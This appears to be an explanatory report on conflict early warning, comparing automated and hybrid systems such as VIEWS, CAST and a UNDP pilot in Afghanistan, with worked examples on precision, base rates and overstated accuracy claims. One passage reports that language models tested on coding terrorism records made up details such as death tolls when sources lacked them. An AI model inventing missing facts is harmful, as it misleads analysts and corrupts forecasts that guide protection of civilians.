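# Hybrid and fully automated conflict early warning: accuracy, risks, co-design and legitimacy

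## Conflict early warning and the place of people in it

Conflict early warning is the collection and analysis of information to say where and when organised violence may begin or worsen. Governments, United Nations agencies, regional bodies such as the African Union, research institutes, aid organisations and some communities living with the threat run early warning systems so that somebody can act before people die. This action is called early response. For example, a mediator might visit two quarrelling villages, a mission might send a patrol, an aid agency might move food, or a family might leave for a few weeks.

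Sweijs and Teer (2022), in *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*, define a warning as a "timely message to alert appropriate actors" that lets them prevent, soften or prepare for a crisis. By this definition, a forecast that nobody reads is not a warning. Many warnings reach the right people but still lead to no timely action, which practitioners call the warning-response gap. This gap matters more as wars become more common. Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, count over 60 armed conflicts in 2024, a third more than ten years earlier.

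People once did nearly all the work of conflict early warning. Statistical models and machine learning (software that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones) now do much of it, and specialists disagree about how much should be automated.

### From data to response

Five steps lead from an event on the ground to an action.

| Step | What happens | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
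| Collect data | Reports of clashes, threats, deaths or food prices become records | Field monitors, journalists, staff of data projects; increasingly, software that reads news and social media |
| Forecast | An estimate emerges of how likely violence is in a given place and period | Modelling teams at universities, institutes and ministries; country analysts |
| Turn the forecast into an alert | The estimate crosses a preset line, or an analyst judges the risk high enough, and a message follows | Software, or an analyst |
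| Review | A person checks the alert, then passes it on, changes it or drops it | Analysts and desk officers, sometimes with local contacts; in some systems nobody |
| Respond | Decision-makers choose an action and others carry it out | Officials and diplomats; then mediators, police, aid workers and local leaders |

The first step mostly uses event data, which are records of violent or political events with their date, place, actors and deaths. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), a paper on forecasting conflict deaths, treats the recorded events as reasonably accurate about location and death toll. It is much harder to establish how much violence goes unrecorded. Violence in a valley with no journalist and no phone signal may therefore be missing from the data a model uses, making the valley appear peaceful.

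Sweijs and Teer describe how the later steps would ideally work. Once the risk crosses the threshold, an analyst turns the signal into a short brief in a fixed format. A credible person takes it to decision-makers, who debate it and may use set criteria and a menu of interventions. Frontline responders and local partners then act. In this version, people are involved in every step after the threshold is crossed, and they also choose the threshold.

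### How models entered the field

Systematic work on early warning gathered pace in the 1970s and early 1980s, as Sweijs and Teer recount, and the UN refugee agency was developing its own way to anticipate refugee movements. The genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia in the 1990s led to new funding and expert groups. Nyheim (2015), in *Early warning and response to violent conflict*, divides the systems that followed into three generations. From 1995 they were centralised, with analysts at headquarters writing mainly for their own institution. From 1999 newer systems added field monitors and began to propose responses as well as predict conflict. From 2003 a third generation developed in the conflict areas themselves, where the monitor and the responder are often the same person. Nyheim's example is CEWARN, the early warning mechanism of a bloc of East African states. Someone who hears in the market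 that a cattle raid is coming and goes straight to the elders has completed all five steps in an afternoon. All three generations were still in operation when Nyheim wrote.

The shift from human reporters to machines was uneven. First-generation systems already mixed statistics with written analysis, and the field then declined for about a decade. After the attacks of September 2001, according to Sweijs and Teer, European governments and the United States moved attention and money to counter-terrorism. The financial crisis of 2008 reduced budgets further, and the Arab uprisings then caught many governments unprepared. Atrocities in Syria, Iraq and Libya revived interest, and by that time computing had changed. *Reflections on the Evolution of Conflict Early Warning* (Muggah and Whitlock, 2022) traces the growing influence of machine learning and of software that extracts information from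 ordinary text, but still places lack of political will at the core of the gap between warning and response.

Monnier and colleagues report that some people now speak of a fifth generation, which applies deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) to very detailed data. Their example is Palantir's Gotham platform, which pairs forecasts with decision trees that recommend a response, and so extends the use of software towards the last of the five steps.

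Ordinary practice was well behind this in 2025. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane et al., 2025) summarises a European Commission workshop held that March, for which the organisers surveyed participating policymakers. Most respondents used quantitative data regularly, but few had taken up AI tools, and they cited poor access, lack of training and doubts about data quality. Not all specialists want automation to expand on its own. *Preventing climate change related conflict* (2026), a brief from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), urges funders to prioritise locally embedded, participatory systems and to balance technical sophistication against local needs.

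### One district, three designs

Karvane is an invented district with a market town and a river, where farmers live on one bank and herders cross in the dry season. On a Monday night, a model puts the chance of a deadly clash there in the coming month at 14 percent, up from 3 percent at its last run and above the alert threshold of 10 percent. The increase comes largely from three news items about a single brawl, which the software counted as three incidents. *Can Emerging Technologies Lead a Revival of Conflict Early Warning/Early Action?* (Panic, 2022) lists such duplication among the common problems of event data drawn from news. Meanwhile, a candidate plans to hold a rally at the river crossing on market day, and no newspaper has mentioned it.

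In one design, the model's alert goes out without anyone checking it. By Tuesday morning the interior ministry, two aid agencies and the town's peace committee have all received the figure. The alert is fast and costs almost nothing to send, but it is right for the wrong reason. The committee members saw the brawl and know it was minor, so they may take the next message less seriously.

Suppose an analyst reviews the model's alert before it reaches readers. She opens the three news items and sees that they describe the same brawl. She could reasonably drop the alert based on what she has read, but that would be a mistake given the rally. If she calls a teacher in the town, she learns about the rally and passes the alert on by Thursday with a better reason for it. The review delays the alert by two days, and nearly all of the review's value comes from the phone call.

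Another office might have the analyst write the warning herself and consult the model as she works. She learns of the rally from her contacts, drafts a page on what could happen at the crossing, and then considers the model's 14 percent as one source among several. Her readers will probably understand this warning best. But the model cannot raise the alarm by itself, so if she covers nine districts and knows nobody in Karvane, its figure may go unseen until she happens to check.

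The unchecked alert comes from a fully automated system, which sends model output to users as an alert without anyone checking it first. The other two designs are hybrid, because a model and human judgement both shape the forecast, the alert or the decision to issue it. "Fully automated" and "hybrid" mark the ends of a range. Even in the most automated system, people choose the data and set the threshold, and they usually carry out the response. The unchecked design differs in that nobody looks at Karvane in particular before the alert goes out.

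Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a general scheme for such cases in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. They also warn that automation changes the work left to people and can add new demands for coordination, which is roughly what happened to the analyst who had three links to open and a deadline to meet.

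Panic describes several real systems that are mixed in this way. In Syria, the company Hala Systems first had people search social media for reports of airstrikes, a slow and distressing job, and later automated this collection with software. In West Africa, field staff wrote weekly situation reports from 15 countries, and a contractor fed risk scores for 2012 to 2020 into a forecasting model, so people collected the information and the model made the forecasts. The UN peacekeeping mission in Mali did almost the reverse, with authorised staff sending in warnings by text message or phone and an app immediately emailing requests for a response.

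The European Union's conflict early warning system automates the first step, and officials make the final choice. *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024) describes how a statistical index ranks countries by risk, how intelligence and expert assessments supplement it, and how senior managers cut a list of 20 cases to 10 priorities.

An article from the United Nations University uses "hybrid" differently, for systems that combine complex models with simpler, more readable ones. This can mislead, because such a system could still be fully automated in the sense that matters for Karvane.

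### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a country has 1,000 districts, all at peace, and in a given month violence breaks out in 10 of them. The base rate, meaning how often the predicted event happens among all the cases considered, is 1 percent. A system sends 40 alerts, and outbreaks follow 8 of them. Its recall, the share of real outbreaks it warned of, is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. Its precision, the share of alerts that an outbreak followed, is 8 out of 40, or 20 percent. In the usual notation, with TP for correct alerts, FP for false alarms and FN for missed outbreaks:

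$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Plain accuracy is close to useless here. The system judged 966 of the 1,000 districts correctly, or 96.6 percent, but a system that never issued a warning would score 99 percent. The false positive rate, the share of quiet districts that received an alert, is also misleading. It is only about 3 percent (32 of 990), even though four in five alerts were false. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) argues on these grounds that the ROC curve, a popular chart of recall against the false positive rate, is generally the wrong tool for rare events such as war, and recommends plotting precision against recall.

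The base rate does much of the work. Writing $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $b$ for the base rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If the system is used in a region where violence breaks out in 20 percent of districts, and its recall and false positive rate stay the same, its precision rises from 20 percent to about 86 percent even though the model is no better. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate of violence.

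Lowering the threshold catches more outbreaks but usually sends more false alarms, so the choice of threshold depends on which error the system's owners fear more. Bressan reports that the developers of the EU's model chose to err towards false alarms rather than underestimate risk. Acting on a warning can also lower measured precision. If the peace committee in Karvane heeds the alert and calms the crossing, the alert is scored as a false alarm.

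Onset is the start of violence in a place that was at peace. Forecasting that a war will still be going next month is comparatively easy, since recent violence tends to be the strongest predictor of more. Countries already at war, such as Yemen, are therefore at the top of the EU's ranking, while the data-driven part of the system is poor at predicting outbreaks in places with little recent violence in or around them. Schvitz and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 workshop heard the same about machine learning in general. A system can thus score well on onsets and continuing wars combined while missing the onsets, where a warning would tell people something they didn't already know.

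Figures from different systems are hard to compare. Recall for whole countries over four years, for example, measures something different from recall for districts over one month. Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024), in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, found that key parameters varied considerably between systems, although the systems overlapped a good deal on which countries were most at risk.

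### Three meanings of legitimacy

People who ask whether an early warning system is legitimate may be asking whether it is justified: whether it protects more people than it endangers, and whether whoever runs it has the right to monitor Karvane. Opinion polls can't settle these questions, because the answers depend on the reasons for and against the system.

They may instead be asking about fair procedure: who had a say in what the system counts as violence, whether it applies the same rules to farmers and herders, and whether a resident can get a false record corrected. Co-design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it share real influence over its design, is most directly relevant to these questions.

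They may also mean perceived legitimacy, which is the belief of affected people that a system or decision is rightful and deserves acceptance. Researchers can measure this belief, at least in principle, by asking them.

The three do not always go together. Sweijs and Teer recommend keeping a system closed so that malicious actors cannot exploit its findings. That may well be justified on safety grounds, but it also leaves the herders unable to see or contest what the system holds about them. They also count a better reputation for the organisation among the benefits of a warning system, but a poor system with good publicity could earn that too. They warn that ignoring local views is a risk and that including them can politicise the process. For example, a panel dominated by farmers might raise acceptance of the system on one bank of the river and destroy it on the other.

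It also matters who accepts the system. Bressan recommends that decision-makers take part in scenario exercises so that the results are ones "that they see as legitimate". Schvitz and colleagues likewise record resistance to algorithmic decision-making among policymakers. Officials' confidence in a forecast may determine whether they respond to it, but it isn't evidence of what people in Karvane think of the system.

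## How a fully automated system produces an alert

An automated calculation produced the 14 percent figure for Karvane without anyone thinking about Karvane. Two working systems show what such a calculation involves. VIEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System) forecasts deaths, and CAST (the Conflict Alert System) forecasts violent events. Both teams publish their forecasts and describe their methods, so readers can trace how the input records become a forecast.

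### VIEWS and the forecast for Sudan

Late in 2025, VIEWS forecast 4,300 battle deaths in Sudan in 2026. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, PRIO (2025), which develops VIEWS with Uppsala University, published the forecast in a list of ten countries, from Ukraine (28,300) to Burkina Faso (1,200).

The most important input is past violence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records deaths in fighting that involves a government. VIEWS combines UCDP's provisional records for recent months with data on social and economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. A presentation by VIEWS (2023) gives conflict history an importance score of 0.877, compared with 0.212 for population size and 0.123 for democracy.

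According to its code repository, VIEWS uses an ensemble, a set of smaller models that together produce one forecast. Each sub-model has its own input variables and algorithm. During training, the algorithm searches past months for patterns that link the variables to the deaths that followed. It then uses those patterns and the newest data to estimate deaths in future months. VIEWS updates its forecasts every month and looks up to three years ahead. Adding up twelve monthly forecasts gives an annual total such as Sudan's.

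That total had more than doubled in a month, but it was still well below the about 7,200 deaths that UCDP had recorded in Sudan in 2025 by then. The forecast for Ukraine was less than half of the 59,600 deaths recorded there. PRIO acknowledges that VIEWS tends to be conservative, and explains that the model allows for the possibility of the war in Ukraine ending during the year.

### CAST, from province to world

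ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), an organisation whose human coders record political violence around the world, runs CAST largely on its own data. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system forecasts the numbers of battles, explosions and other remote attacks, and attacks on civilians for every country and every province or equivalent. Each week, ACLED publishes new forecasts for the next six four-week periods, or nearly six months.

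The inputs for a province include last month's violent events and deaths, protests and riots, violence in neighbouring provinces, how concentrated the violence is among a few armed groups, and any ceasefire or peace deal in the previous six months. Data on population, infant mortality and political institutions change more slowly and help tell one place from another. A time trend picks up seasonal patterns.

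CAST's algorithm builds decision trees. Each tree sorts provinces by simple tests, such as whether there were more than five battles last month, and assigns a number to the end of each branch. A single tree is crude, so the algorithm builds a long series of them, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors, and combines their results. This technique is called gradient boosting. Because most of the counts CAST has to predict are zero, ACLED trains the model with the Tweedie objective, a scoring rule that suits such data.

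The model makes separate forecasts for provinces, countries and the world, and these may not add up. If the forecasts for a country's provinces total 52 battles but the forecast for the country is 46, another algorithm adjusts all the numbers as little as possible to make them agree.

ACLED also estimates how far off each forecast might be. It reruns the model over past periods and stores the errors by place and by how far ahead the model was forecasting. Suppose the forecast for a province is 12 events, and in 95 percent of past runs the true count fell between 5 below and 9 above the forecast. Ignoring some smoothing, CAST would then give a low figure of 7 and a high figure of 21. None of these stages requires anyone to make a judgement about a particular province.

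The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, so the range is narrowest in quiet provinces, where an outbreak would be most surprising. In a province that has been quiet since January 2018, when CAST's training data begin, past errors are tiny, so the high figure will probably be close to zero.

### A range of deaths instead of one number

If a rural area has a 5 percent chance of an attack next month that would kill 40 people, the most likely number of deaths is zero and the average is two. An aid agency could not tell from either figure that there is a small chance of 40 deaths. National totals can mislead in the same way. If a war had an even chance of stopping at once or of killing 56,000 people in a year, the average forecast would be 28,000, which is far from either outcome.

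*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, which launched a public forecasting competition, reports that most early warning systems still produce a single number. The competition asked instead for the probability of every possible death toll. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, expects such forecasts to be far more useful, as he wrote in the 2025 yearbook of the Barcelona research centre CIDOB. Daniel Mittermaier and three colleagues in Munich describe their entry in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025, revised in March 2026).

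Their model covers Africa and the Middle East in 13,110 grid cells measuring half a degree on each side, or about 55 kilometres at the equator. In an average month, fewer than 0.4 percent of the cells record any deaths from fighting that involves a state. The model has two components, partly because what causes violence to break out may differ from what makes it very deadly. The first estimates the chance that anybody dies in a cell. The second, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if violence occurred. The model then generates 1,000 possible outcomes for each cell and month. If the chance of violence is 5 percent, 50 of these are death tolls from the second component and 950 are zeros. A user can use these outcomes to calculate the chance of any deaths, or of more than 100.

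Data delays make forecasting harder. The team had records only up to April 2024 for its forecast of July 2024 to June 2025, so even the first month it forecast was three months past the model's latest data.

The competition's main measure of success is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbb{1}(x\ge y)\big)^2\,dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of $x$ deaths or fewer, $y$ is the number who died, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}(x\ge y)$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero, and worse forecasts score higher. In tests on the years 2018 to 2023, the team's main model scored better every year than a forecast of no deaths anywhere, but only by about 12 percent in its best year and 1 percent in its worst.

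These gains look small partly because of how the score works. When violence is very rare, even knowing the exact odds barely improves the average score. In the example of a 5 percent chance of 40 deaths, a forecaster who knew the odds exactly would score 1.9 on average, and one who always predicted zero would score 2.0.

Mittermaier and colleagues used simulated forecasts to judge whether their model's small lead over simple benchmarks was meaningful. One such benchmark reuses the past year's deaths in a cell and its neighbours. The lead over the best benchmark averaged 0.007. In the simulation, a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy produced a lead of between 0.018 and 0.027 when the forecasts contained no random error, so the model's lead corresponds to a gain of three or four points, or more if the forecasts are noisy. The lead came from countries where violence occurred. The model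 also ranked first among the competition's grid-cell entries for months that were still in the future when the team submitted its forecasts.

In a part of Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99 percent of the model's possible outcomes were zero deaths, but a significant number of people then died. Elsewhere, the model predicted a higher risk in cells close to active fighting, and nothing happened in some of them. It was better at predicting where people would die than when, and its ranges are still fairly wide. The paper suggests that future systems could reject predictions that are too uncertain to be useful, which would at least give an automated system a rule for not sending an alert.

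### Turning the forecast into an alert

Software needs a rule for turning a forecast into a message or an action. The United Nations humanitarian office, OCHA, had such rules for natural hazards by 2022. In the Philippines, advance action began if the forecast gave a more than 50 percent chance that a typhoon would damage 80,000 houses in a specified area.

The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data (2022) examined whether conflict forecasts could trigger aid in the same way, and advised against relying on them alone. It found that models predicted new conflicts poorly and drew most of their predictive power from conflicts already under way. It also found no clear link between the predicted violence and the help people would need. Some models count a single death in a country in a month as conflict, so their forecasts are of very little use for deciding how much food or shelter to send.

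How well a forecast performs can depend on its form. In the review's example of Mali, a model might predict that there will be conflict in a given month, that the chance of conflict is 75 percent, or that 33 people will die. The probability can be sound even where the yes-or-no forecast performs badly. If violence follows a quarter of all forecasts of 25 percent, those forecasts are exactly right, but three out of four alerts based on them would be false. The review accepts that probabilities may perform better than yes-or-no forecasts, but it does not find a way to use them in a scheme that needs a fixed trigger.

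### Continuing wars and new outbreaks

VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023, according to PRIO. This mostly tests whether the system can predict that existing wars will continue. Copying the previous year's list would probably also work quite well, but PRIO gives no score for that comparison.

By CAST's own figures, it forecast 14,267 violent events worldwide for April 2025, and ACLED (2025) counted 542 more, a difference of 4 percent. This global difference understates the errors in the forecast, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Explosions and remote attacks exceeded their forecast by 891, so battles and attacks on civilians together must have fallen about 349 short of theirs. CAST predicted too little violence in Yemen, Palestine and Ukraine and too much in Sudan and Syria. Only six of the countries and territories with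 at least 20 violent events were within 5 percent of their forecast.

The monthly report does not give separate results for places that had been at peace, so the 4 percent figure does not show whether CAST would have predicted a new war. This omission fits the system's stated purpose. The Paris Peace Forum's project description, *CAST* (2023), stresses the occurrence and escalation of events "rather than only" the onset of conflict.

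The developers' presentation of VIEWS states that the model works well for current conflicts, where most violence happens, but that "forecasting onset of conflict is very hard". In May 2026 The Economist reported that an analyst at the United Nations Development Programme considers all models unreliable at predicting onset. This agrees with OCHA's review from four years earlier, so newer algorithms do not seem to have solved the problem.

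*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* helps to explain why outbreaks of war are hard to predict. They are rare, so a model has few examples from which to learn a complicated pattern. Poverty and weak institutions raise the risk of war, but they change too slowly to show which month it will start. The only detailed data that change quickly are often records of violence, and a peaceful district has none. Data on the intentions of armed groups' leaders are usually missing altogether. VIEWS has proposed giving outbreaks more weight when it trains its models, which may help but cannot supply the missing data.

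OCHA's review also suggested trying skilled human forecasters and prediction markets. A method from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, described in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, uses human forecasters. Specialists write scenarios, break them down into signs to watch for, and turn these into questions with checkable answers. A crowd of forecasters then estimates probabilities, which feed back into the scenarios. As published, the method is not fully automated because it relies on specialists, project managers and policymakers throughout, although software could average the crowd's answers and send them on unvetted. The RAND forecasting programme behind it has closed. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), also from RAND, presents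 forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods, not a replacement.

### The 86 percent figure

The Water, Peace and Security partnership, which includes the World Resources Institute (WRI), launched a global early warning tool in December 2019. WRI's press release, *Significant Risk of Water-Related Conflict in Parts of Iraq, Iran, Mali, Nigeria* (2019), advertised an "86% success rate". NUPI later described the figure as a claim of 86 percent accuracy and questioned its practical value.

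The tool's long-term model forecasts whether organised violence will kill at least ten people in a region over the next twelve months. It is a random forest, which uses the majority prediction of many decision trees. On past data, its recall was 86 percent, meaning it caught that share of the conflicts that occurred.

Water, Peace and Security reports separate results for ongoing and emerging conflicts. The model caught more than nine in ten ongoing conflicts, and less than 1 percent of its forecasts of ongoing conflict were false. It caught six in ten emerging conflicts, and about 80 percent of its forecasts of emerging conflict were false. The table shows an invented set of 100 conflicts that fits these rates.

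| | Ongoing | Emerging | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that occur | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Conflicts the model catches | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| False alarms | fewer than 1 | 48 | about 48 |
| Share of forecasts that are false | under 1% | 80% | about 36% |

Most of the 86 percent comes from wars that were already under way, and nearly all the false alarms come from places where a warning would provide new information. The original model may have been worse overall than the table suggests, because WRI's *Leveraging Water Data in a Machine Learning–Based Model for Forecasting Violent Conflict* reports that half of the model's conflict predictions were false. The figures are also old, since they measure performance in the first half of 2018.

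The model over-predicts by design, because its developers would rather forecast a conflict that doesn't happen than miss a real one. They compare it to an initial medical screening, which flags every worrying case for further examination, and tell users to treat forecasts of emerging conflict only as a first screening. This design is reasonable as long as somebody carries out the further examination, but in a fully automated system nobody does. NUPI objects that false positives can waste the capacity for prevention, and that the model finds correlations without explaining them, so an official who receives an alert still does not know what to do about it.

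WRI found that water-related variables were correlated with conflict but were not significant for the model's forecasts. They mattered more when the researchers looked only at emerging conflicts or lowered the death threshold.

A second model in the tool predicts the number of violent events in each province over the next two months. Its average error is 44 percent smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the last observed number. Water, Peace and Security tells users to expect predictions to be within about two events of the actual number. In a province that normally has no violent events, though, that margin covers both continued peace and an outbreak of violence. The team chose to count events because it considers death tolls the most biased and poorly reported part of conflict data. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* treats recorded death tolls as more reliable, so developers disagree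 about which quantity is safest to predict.

### Sixteen outbreaks, 98 false alarms

A system does not need to be badly built to produce many false alarms. Take 1,000 peaceful districts again, but suppose that violence will break out in 20 of them this month. The system has a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, so it sends alerts for 16 of the 20 outbreaks and for 98 of the 980 districts that stay quiet. Its precision is

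$$\frac{16}{16+98}\approx 14\%$$

About six out of every seven alerts are false, and four outbreaks come without any warning. Even if the system caught all 20 outbreaks, precision would rise only to 17 percent at the same false positive rate. To get one true alert for every false one at the original recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 10 percent to 1.6 percent. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alerts but also lose some of the 16 correct ones. A human reviewer can improve precision only by picking out the false alerts and dropping them.

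Even so, an alert that states a one-in-seven chance of violence may justify a phone call or a visit by a mediator.

### What automation does well

Coverage is the clearest advantage. CAST produces forecasts for every country and province each week, and the Munich model covers 13,110 cells a month. No ministry could employ enough analysts to write a page on each. Most of the cells will see no conflict, but an office that watches only the places it already worries about is unlikely to notice trouble elsewhere.

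Building the data pipeline and checking the model require skilled people, but after that, forecasting for another district adds little work. ACLED chose its algorithm partly because it trains quickly enough for the team to retune the model every week.

An automated system applies the same procedure everywhere. Two analysts may read the same report on a cattle raid and reach different conclusions, and either may judge it differently when tired. A model with fixed settings gives the same output whenever it receives the same data. Its developers can run it on past years and count the errors, which is much harder to do with an analyst's judgment. But a consistent model can still be unfair. If the data miss most attacks on herders, the model will underestimate the danger to herders every time.

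Not all developers test their systems properly. *Machine learning for humanitarian forecasting* (Gavrilă, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviewed 32 publications, found that many of the models lacked transparent validation and thorough error analysis. VIEWS is easier to check because outsiders can inspect its code.

Automation can also protect a forecast from local political pressure. An analyst in a provincial capital may hesitate to write that the governor's allies are arming young men, particularly if the governor can have her expelled. The governor can't put that pressure on a model that runs in Oslo, but he may still be able to influence its data, for instance by keeping reporters out of a district. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* lists deliberate misrepresentation by governments among the faults of social and political data, and notes that news sources select events partly according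 to their own preferences.

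## Where human judgement enters a hybrid system

Supporters of hybrid systems argue that people know the local context, catch false reports, explain forecasts and take responsibility for decisions. For example, a governor who keeps reporters out of a district can distort a model's forecasts, but a researcher who follows the district every week may notice that the local paper has stopped publishing.

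People can exercise judgement at five points in a hybrid system: recording events, choosing indicators, verifying reports, adjusting or explaining the forecast, and deciding whether to warn. A fully automated system has nobody at the last two points, but it may still depend heavily on human judgement at the first three.

### Recording events

CAST's automated forecasts depend on records compiled by human researchers. ACLED pays about 150 of them worldwide to track violence and unrest, according to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). ACLED publishes more than 375,000 events a year, drawn from over 5,000 sources in more than 100 languages. Split evenly, that would be about 48 events per researcher per week.

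Each week, ACLED researchers who know the local languages and politics go through a fixed list of sources and record who did what, where and when, following a codebook (ACLED, 2023). They add a death toll if the sources give one, and score how precisely they know the place and date. Each researcher then reviews the week's work, a manager compares it with the rest of the region, and a third person checks that researchers interpret the rules the same way across regions. After these three reviews, software checks the formatting.

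Some of these decisions are hard. Suppose armed men kill four people at a farm in Karvane. An ACLED researcher has to decide whether the four were militia members who fired back, which makes the event a battle, or unarmed farmhands, which makes it an attack on civilians. CAST separately forecasts how many events of each type ACLED's researchers will record, so the choice changes both the model's training data and the count later used to score its forecast.

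The people who code events may also have to revise their entries. Early reports often leave out who the attackers were, so ACLED records an unidentified armed group and corrects the entry if somebody later claims responsibility. Death tolls change too, for instance when a human rights organisation publishes a fuller investigation. Forecasts made before a correction use the original entry.

Hart (2025), ACLED's head of global data collection, told a security conference in *Assessing Challenges* that ACLED now uses software to gather some source material and tag events, while regional specialists still do the coding. He named cost and speed as the main weaknesses of this model, and said that AI-driven datasets compete on speed, sometimes by sacrificing transparency.

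Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, tested how much more of the work a machine could take over, using the Global Terrorism Database, another collection that experts code by hand. The first task was to group news documents by event, which is the task that went wrong with the brawl in Karvane. Experts sorted 500 documents into 371 sets. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, reproduced 203 of those sets exactly when the researchers had it first split long news digests into single stories, compared with 12 for the database's existing word-matching software.

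For the second task, experts extracted nine details, such as the weapon, the place and the number killed, from 212 sets of documents. They worked 25 percent faster when they could see the model's suggestions. They accepted its answer for the country 92 percent of the time and for the exact location 40 percent of the time. They also agreed with each other more often, although this may be because they copied the same suggestions.

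When the documents did not give a detail, most of the models Gu and colleagues tested identified it as missing in only about a quarter of cases and made up an answer in the rest. An invented death toll would do real damage in a system that forecasts deaths. But these models were far behind the best ones available by late 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date, and the time saved by the experts may be too.

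### Choosing indicators in Afghanistan

Aras and Westlake (2025), in *Advancing early warning mechanisms*, describe a system in which people did most of their work before any model ran. They call the approach "augmented intelligence", meaning software that supplements experts instead of replacing them. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN's political mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) piloted the system together. Aras works for UNAMA, and UNDP paid for the research.

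The pilot forecast how vulnerable each province would be to shocks such as drought or economic collapse, so that UNDP could direct its work on poverty and hunger and identify places where conditions were about to worsen. It did not forecast violence, so its results are only indirect evidence about conflict early warning, although Aras and Westlake present it as a model for the UN's warning systems.

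UNDP's experts divided vulnerability into four components: economic, financial, environmental and essential services. Under these they listed 12 factors, 49 indicators and 146 finer "indications", repeatedly checking the list against the available data. They also marked which indicators belonged to which component. Aras and Westlake justify this level of detail by arguing that people mostly notice strong signals, which tend to come late, whereas software can follow many weak ones.

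A national dataset held 98 indicators (the article does not explain how 49 became 98), and a provincial one held 102 features from sources such as the World Food Programme. Software estimated missing values, then averaged the provincial features up to the national level, giving more weight to densely populated provinces, so that the two datasets could be compared.

Next, six algorithms, from simple linear regression to random forests, repeatedly discarded the features that helped least in predicting each indicator. The team kept any feature that at least one algorithm had retained. For each of the 98 indicators, they trained models and used the one with the smallest error to forecast the indicator a year ahead. To score each component, the software weighted each indicator by its correlation with that component, added the results, and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 4.

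The last step combines the economic, financial, environmental and essential-service scores into one multidimensional vulnerability level, or MVL:

$$\text{MVL}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\left(Ec^2+Fi^2+En^2+Es^2\right)}$$

A province with scores of 3.5, 1, 1 and 1.5 gets an MVL of about 2.03, which counts as "high". Its plain average would be 1.75, or "medium", so the formula gives extra weight to one severe problem. The levels are also relative, so a province rated "low" is doing better than the others in Afghanistan that year but may still be desperately poor.

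Human judgement enters Aras and Westlake's system through the framework, the equal weights and the cut-offs between levels. They assume, based on the experts' opinion, that the components cause vulnerability, and the correlations in the later steps cannot test that assumption. They describe no stage at which an expert reviewed a province's forecast and changed it.

### What 70 to 80 percent accuracy means

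Aras and Westlake report an accuracy of 70 to 80 percent, which applies to forecasts of the indicators underlying a province's vulnerability class. An indicator counts as accurate if the average error of its forecast, as a percentage of the true value, is below a chosen cut-off, and a component's accuracy is the share of its indicators that pass. The score cannot be the share of provinces that the model classified correctly, because nobody can observe a province's true vulnerability and no earlier dataset had labelled it.

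The test is lenient at a cut-off of 30 percent. If 40 percent of households lacked clean water, a model forecast of 51 percent would pass. The table gives the share of indicators that passed at each cut-off. Its last row is a plain average of the four components.

| Component | Error under 10% | Under 20% | Under 25% | Under 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 80% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Financial | 29% | 48% | 55% | 57% |
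| Environmental | 87% | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Essential services | 36% | 49% | 64% | 68% |
| Overall, as reported | 60% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Overall, plain average | 58% | 67% | 74% | 77% |

The reported range of 70 to 80 percent seems to come from rounding 74 and 77 to the nearest ten. Both figures still meet the project's targets of 70 percent at the 25 percent cut-off and 75 percent at the 30 percent cut-off. The overall figure doesn't show how much accuracy differed between components. The model did well on economic and environmental indicators but poorly on financial ones, getting fewer than three in ten of the financial indicators to within 10 percent.

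The most serious problem is probably that the data covered only three years. The team tested its models by leaving out one observation at a time, training on the rest and predicting the missing one. With one value per year, each model learned from two years and predicted the third. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so a good fit to two years is no evidence of a real pattern. The models could also draw on 102 features. Three yearly values can be ranked in six ways, so about 17 of those features would match the ranking of any given indicator by chance.

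For each indicator, the team then picked the model with the lowest error on the left-out years. Selecting models this way makes their errors look smaller than they will be in future. Aras and Westlake report no test on a year that played no part in the choice. Their error formula also averages over years and has no term for provinces, while the maps UNDP would use rank provinces.

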